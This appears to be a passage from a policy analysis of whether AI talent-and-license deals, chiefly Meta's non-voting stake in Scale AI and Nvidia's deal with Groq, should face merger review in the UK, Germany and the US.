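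| Price | About $650 million (reported) | About $2.7 billion (reported) | About $14.3 billion |
| Merger filing | None known | None known | None required in the US |
| Inquiry | UK, Germany, EU; FTC (reported) | DOJ (reported) | None publicly known |
| Outcome | UK clearance; German and EU cases closed without review; no public FTC result | No public result | No known action |

The price rises from left to right, while the share of staff who moved falls from nearly all to less than 1%. Only Meta bought shares. The legal theory applied to Microsoft's deal therefore fits Meta's poorly, and a case against the Scale deal would have to start from Meta's stake.

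### Could the UK or Germany have reviewed Meta–Scale?

SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies corporate power, argued that the UK and Germany could and should act. In *The next big power grab in AI*, Silva and Çavuş point out that Scale has subsidiaries in both countries, and that both countries' laws cover significant influence as well as outright control. They also warn that Meta could limit its competitors' distribution, or make their service worse, on a Scale platform through which customers use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

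Under UK law, Meta did not acquire an enterprise by hiring Wang and about ten colleagues, because Scale's business stayed with Scale. But Scale as a whole is plainly an enterprise, so the question is whether the 49% stake gave Meta control of it. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", which the CMA defines as the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, including its strategy, budget and choice of senior managers. An investor can have material influence without running the company from day to day or ever using that influence.

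Meta's stake is far above the size at which the CMA usually finds material influence, but it carries no votes. The CMA generally finds material influence above 25% and occasionally at 15% or less, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). The law firm Willkie's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) gives as examples the broadcaster BSkyB's 17.9% stake in its competitor ITV and Amazon's stake of about 16% in the delivery company Deliveroo. A stake above 25% matters largely because its votes can block major shareholder resolutions, which Meta's stake cannot do.

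Google's investment in Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a closer parallel. Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt, supplied computing power and distributed Anthropic's models, and the CMA found no material influence, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. The law firm Clifford Chance, in asking for clearer guidance, noted that because Google had no votes or board seat, the CMA looked at whether its other rights gave it more influence than such a stake normally would. Weil, another law firm, says the non-exclusive computing and distribution agreements counted in Google's favor.

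The CMA concluded, however, that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI, even though by 2025 Microsoft had no right to appoint a director and its votes covered little beyond ordinary investor protections. The CMA based this on Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion, OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computing power and the close ties between the companies.

Scale falls between Anthropic and OpenAI. Wang's board seat gives Meta a connection that Google lacked at Anthropic, even with restrictions on what Wang can see. Scale's reliance on Meta's business matters more, now that Google has pulled back. If Meta provides a large part of Scale's revenue, Scale's managers have reason to consider Meta's wishes whatever rights its shares carry, and the case for material influence is good. Neither company has published how much of Scale's revenue comes from Meta.

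Meta's deal would probably have met the size test. Its social media business very likely meets both parts of the hybrid test, and a UK subsidiary may well give Scale the necessary connection to the UK.

Meta's lack of votes would matter less in Germany, where buying 25% of a company's capital or votes counts as a merger. The price is also many times the €400 million threshold. Scale would still need substantial operations in Germany, and the Inflection case shows that this requirement can keep a deal from being reviewed. A subsidiary alone does not prove that Scale's operations there are substantial.

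Neither authority is publicly known to have opened a case on the Scale deal, and the CMA is almost certainly too late to open one now. Meta had completed the purchase by the end of June 2025, so the CMA's four-month limit ran out by the end of October unless the CMA extended it, as it did by about two months for Inflection. The same limit kept the CMA from reviewing the influence Microsoft gained over OpenAI in 2019, so it could only examine whether Microsoft's control had increased since then. Meta would face the same question if it later gained votes in Scale or began to direct Scale's policy.

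## Should deals like these be reviewed as mergers?

There is a good case for requiring companies to report the largest of these deals before closing, because by the time an authority learns of one later, the key people and customers may already have left. The case for presuming that such deals harm competition is weaker, because the evidence of harm varies. It is stronger for Nvidia's December 2025 deal with the chip designer Groq than for Meta's stake in Scale.

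### The case for review

U.S. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal argued for review in a February 2026 letter to the FTC and the DOJ. Warren had already called in June 2025 for an investigation of the Scale deal. The senators argue that large technology companies use such deals to gather talent and information without the scrutiny a merger would bring, and that the resulting consolidation could raise prices and stifle innovation. They want the agencies to block or reverse any deal that breaks the law.

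Their argument assumes that a startup can stop being a serious competitor without being bought. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that antitrust law mostly focuses on transfers of legal control, which used to go together with control of the business. A license-and-hire deal separates the two. The startup may still license its technology to others, but the technology is worth much less without the engineers who built it. Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's AI staff did not know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI.

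Scale kept nearly all its staff, so its problem was different. Google and other labs had been willing to share sensitive work with Scale while no competitor owned a large part of it, and Meta's purchase of the stake was enough to end that neutrality.

A startup can still have value after such a deal. In July 2025 Google agreed to a $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant. Google took a non-exclusive license and hired Windsurf's chief executive, another co-founder and its research and development team. Cognition AI bought the rest of the company the same month.

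The best argument for review is that these deals can be difficult to unwind once completed, as FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. He also said that companies think they don't have to report them. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an article in the newsletter Competition on the Merits, argues that unwinding is less of a problem here because the companies have not combined any physical assets. That is true of Meta's shares, but much less true of a deal whose main value was a team that has already moved.

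The same article argues that these deals do not escape review. It says the agencies certainly examined the Inflection, Character.AI and Groq deals and can sue after closing. But it concedes that buyers gain a legal advantage as well as speed, because the government can win by predicting harm before a deal closes, whereas judges tend to want evidence of actual harm afterwards. This strengthens the case for advance notice, since a buyer can make a deal harder for the government to challenge just by structuring it differently.

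### The case against

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center in Oregon, opposed a broad filing requirement in its 2026 comments to the agencies. It argues that an employer does not acquire workers, because it only makes offers they can refuse. Under the Clayton Act, human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce".

Nobody in this debate proposes to stop engineers from changing jobs. An ordinary hire involves no payment to the old employer, and a filing rule could be limited to deals where that payment is very large. That limit would also address much of ICLE's concern that a general rule would burden ordinary hiring and licensing.

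ICLE points out that the agencies challenged only 34 of the 2,031 deals that companies reported in fiscal 2024, or 1.7%. From 2004 to 2024, they asked for more information in an average of 2.7% of cases. ICLE uses these figures to show that most filings reveal no problem. The figures also show that filing rarely stops a deal, though a month's wait is a bigger burden in AI than in most industries.

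The two sides disagree less about licenses than they appear to. ICLE argues that a non-exclusive license transfers no competitive position, because the startup can offer the same rights to the buyer's rivals. But it accepts that some licenses are exclusive in practice, and says the agencies can challenge those deals under Section 7. The remaining disagreement is whether the agencies should learn of those deals before or after they close.

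Another objection is that founders and investors need a way to cash out, and that stricter rules would discourage people from starting companies. But license-and-hire deals are often a poor way to cash out. According to Hutchinson, investors in Adept, an AI startup that made such a deal with Amazon in 2024, only got back the $414 million they had put in. Hutchinson also cites an estimate that Inflection's later investors got 1.1 times their money. Quicker review of ordinary acquisitions would help investors more than an exemption for deals that often pay them less. Scale's investors did better, and Hutchinson calls Meta's purchase a "friendlier" version of these deals because it aligned Meta's interests with theirs.

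Some startups were also struggling before their deals with large companies. The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection largely because Inflection was struggling, but it learned how weak the company was by reviewing the deal. And this argument against review doesn't apply to Scale, which already had a large business when Meta invested.

ICLE says that deals between a customer and a supplier that do not compete usually make companies more efficient, and that a company able to hurt rivals by withholding a product could generally do so without a merger. This is its most relevant point for Meta and Scale, but a deal can change a company's motives as well as its power. Scale had nothing to gain from serving Google badly when it was independent, but Meta might gain if Scale did so.

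### What economists have found

In *Acqui-hiring*, Coyle and Polsky (2013) asked why technology companies bought whole startups when they wanted only the engineers. They interviewed people involved in such deals and concluded that social norms were the main reason. Engineers gained more prestige from selling a startup than from quitting it, and they did not want to anger investors they might need again. Taxes also favored a sale. Coyle and Polsky predicted that giving investors their money back would become a norm, and Adept's investors did get their money back.

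This research complicates the case for review because a large payment to a startup may be meant to satisfy its investors and settle claims they might otherwise bring, rather than to hide a merger. It is reasonable to require a filing when a payment is large, but the size of the payment is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, offer a less friendly explanation. In their mathematical model, a large company buys a startup to remove the other employer that would bid for the same worker. Suppose an engineer produces $10 million of value at the startup and $12 million at the large company, enjoys the startup enough to give up $3 million in pay to stay, and will not work for less than $2 million. If the two companies bid against each other, the startup keeps the engineer for $9 million. But if the large company buys the startup,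 it pays the owners $10 million − $2 million = $8 million and the engineer $2 million. Its profit is

$12 million − $8 million − $2 million = $2 million.

The engineer loses $7 million in pay and a job worth another $3 million in enjoyment. The move is also wasteful, because the engineer's work and enjoyment at the startup were together worth $13 million.

In this model, workers always do better when a company hires them directly. That supports ICLE's view that regulators should be slow to treat hiring as a merger. License-and-hire deals fall somewhere between direct hiring and a merger, because a startup that accepts money to let its team leave has probably stopped bidding to keep them. The model is of little help in assessing the Scale deal, in which about ten people moved with a founder who also owned shares.

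Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, model a company that buys a startup mainly to keep its team from a rival. Suppose the team suits the buyer badly, so the purchase wastes $10 million, but a rival that suited the team well would cost the buyer $50 million in lost profit. The purchase then makes sense if the chance of such a rival is above

$10 million ÷ $50 million = 20%.

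This practice, called talent hoarding, can happen even when the startup competes with neither company. But banning these purchases tends to hurt consumers when good matches between teams and buyers are very common, because few purchases are then wasteful, or very rare, because hoarding is then not worth the cost. A ban helps most when good matches are moderately common, though a regulator usually cannot tell how well a team suits its buyer.

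Benkert and colleagues also consider partial stakes that let the investor block a sale to a competitor. These waste less talent than full purchases but happen more often. Nobody has reported that Meta has such a right over Scale.

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census data on individual employees to compare people who joined a company through an acquisition with regular hires. The acquired workers left at a higher rate, which Kim attributes to most of them having no say in the sale. This gives large companies a reason, unrelated to merger review, to make individual job offers.

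None of this research directly examines deals as large as Meta's. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a study of 98 technology acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013, in which the average deal involved about six workers and most prices fell between $2.5 million and $7.5 million.

### Did Scale's loss of customers harm competition?

The senators count Scale's loss of customers as part of the damage. But a supplier can lose customers without any harm to competition if they can easily go elsewhere. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, as a fast-growing neutral ("Switzerland") provider with about $450 million in annual revenue, roughly half of Scale's 2024 revenue. With a neutral supplier of that size available, Meta could not do Google much lasting harm by making Scale unattractive.

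The public evidence suggests that the deal hurt Scale more than it hurt competition, but Mercor's growth does not prove that switching suppliers was easy. Some of that growth may have come from labs that left Scale in a hurry, and those labs may have paid more or lost months of work. To show harm, an investigator would need to know how prices and delivery times changed after June 2025. The labs and their suppliers could provide that information if an agency asked.

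### The US response in 2026

On January 16, 2026, Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine acqui-hires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). On March 25, the FTC and the DOJ requested public comment on the filing system. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies were considering rule changes to cover acqui-hires and some non-exclusive licenses. They also raised concerns about convertible securities, but did not mention large stakes that never carry voting rights.

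The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acqui-hires appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The official went further than Ferguson had in January, but was speaking generally and made no finding about any particular deal.

By June, Ferguson was telling MLex that the FTC had "gotten better" at learning about these deals early. When staff find one before it closes, they can ask for information and judge whether it resembles a merger. He said the FTC was still studying whether its existing tools were enough. He told companies they no longer needed unusual structures, because the FTC would not hold up a lawful deal. No new rule on these deals is publicly known to have followed.

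### Nvidia and Groq

The main US test of a license-and-hire deal now involves Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Groq, which designs chips for inference (running trained AI models). On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip technology. Nvidia also hired several Groq executives, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra.

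Reports differ on the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq. In a March letter to Nvidia, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put it at $20 billion. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gave $17 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that one figure may cover only the license while the other includes the hiring, but notes that nobody has established this.

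The case for harm is stronger in Nvidia's deal with Groq than in Meta's with Scale because Groq competed with Nvidia. The senators put Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data center graphics chips at about 90%, and describe inference as the area where it faced more competition. They also cite a report that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips until the deal ended the talks. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. If that account is right, OpenAI lost an alternative and turned to the dominant supplier. Google, by contrast, left Scale to look for other suppliers.

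The senators asked Nvidia why it had not bought Groq outright, and whether it had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They requested a list of the assets and people Nvidia had acquired, and the share of Groq's workforce it would hire. They also asked whether other companies could still license Groq's chip designs. That last question may matter most, because a non-exclusive license means little if no one else can get one. The senators set a deadline of April 3.

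In September, Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that the DOJ was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The DOJ had opened the inquiry shortly after the deal was announced in December and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web points out that Nvidia defended the result without explaining the deal's structure. Nvidia can also point out that Groq still exists. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild around its remaining business and staff.

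The DOJ could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal, according to the New York Times report. As with Meta, a fine alone would hardly matter to Nvidia. A public finding that Nvidia should have filed would matter more, because other companies use the same structure. Nvidia used it again with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a license and hiring 109 people.

A finding that Nvidia had to file would mostly not apply to Meta and Scale. The DOJ would probably argue that Nvidia's license amounted to a purchase of Groq's assets, but Meta announced no license, and its shares in Scale would still have no votes. A court ruling could, however, clarify what evidence proves that a company chose a deal's structure to avoid review, which would help in any case against Meta.

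### Possible reforms

The agencies could continue to challenge deals one at a time under Section 7. This needs no new law, and Section 7 already covers Meta's stake. Ferguson's effort to find deals early makes this approach more useful, but Meta completed its purchase so quickly that the FTC would have had very little time to gather evidence and ask a court to stop it.

Guidance on the avoidance rule would be the easiest change. The FTC could list the signs that a license is exclusive in practice, such as a startup with nobody left to support other licensees. Companies would then have a better idea of when to file. But Meta's shares in Scale were nonvoting, so guidance would have made that deal reportable only if Meta had an undisclosed right to obtain votes.

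A duty to report license-and-hire deals above a certain price would cover Groq, Inflection and probably Character.AI. It would miss Scale, because Meta announced no license and hired few people. Creating the duty through a new law would be legally safer than through an FTC rule. ICLE argues that the HSR Act does not cover these deals, and in February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the FTC's expanded filing form because the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs.

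Only a requirement to notify regulators before buying a large non-voting stake would clearly have covered Meta's purchase, and Congress would probably have to create it. The US could use Germany's threshold of 25% of a company's capital and add a minimum price of, say, $1 billion, which would exempt most startup funding. Investors could still avoid filing by buying only 24%, but they would have to accept a smaller share of the company.

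If this duty had existed in June 2025, the FTC could have asked Google and OpenAI about the deal before it closed and seen what information Wang would receive as a Scale director. It probably would not have blocked the purchase based on the evidence now public, but it might have obtained stricter limits on Wang's role.
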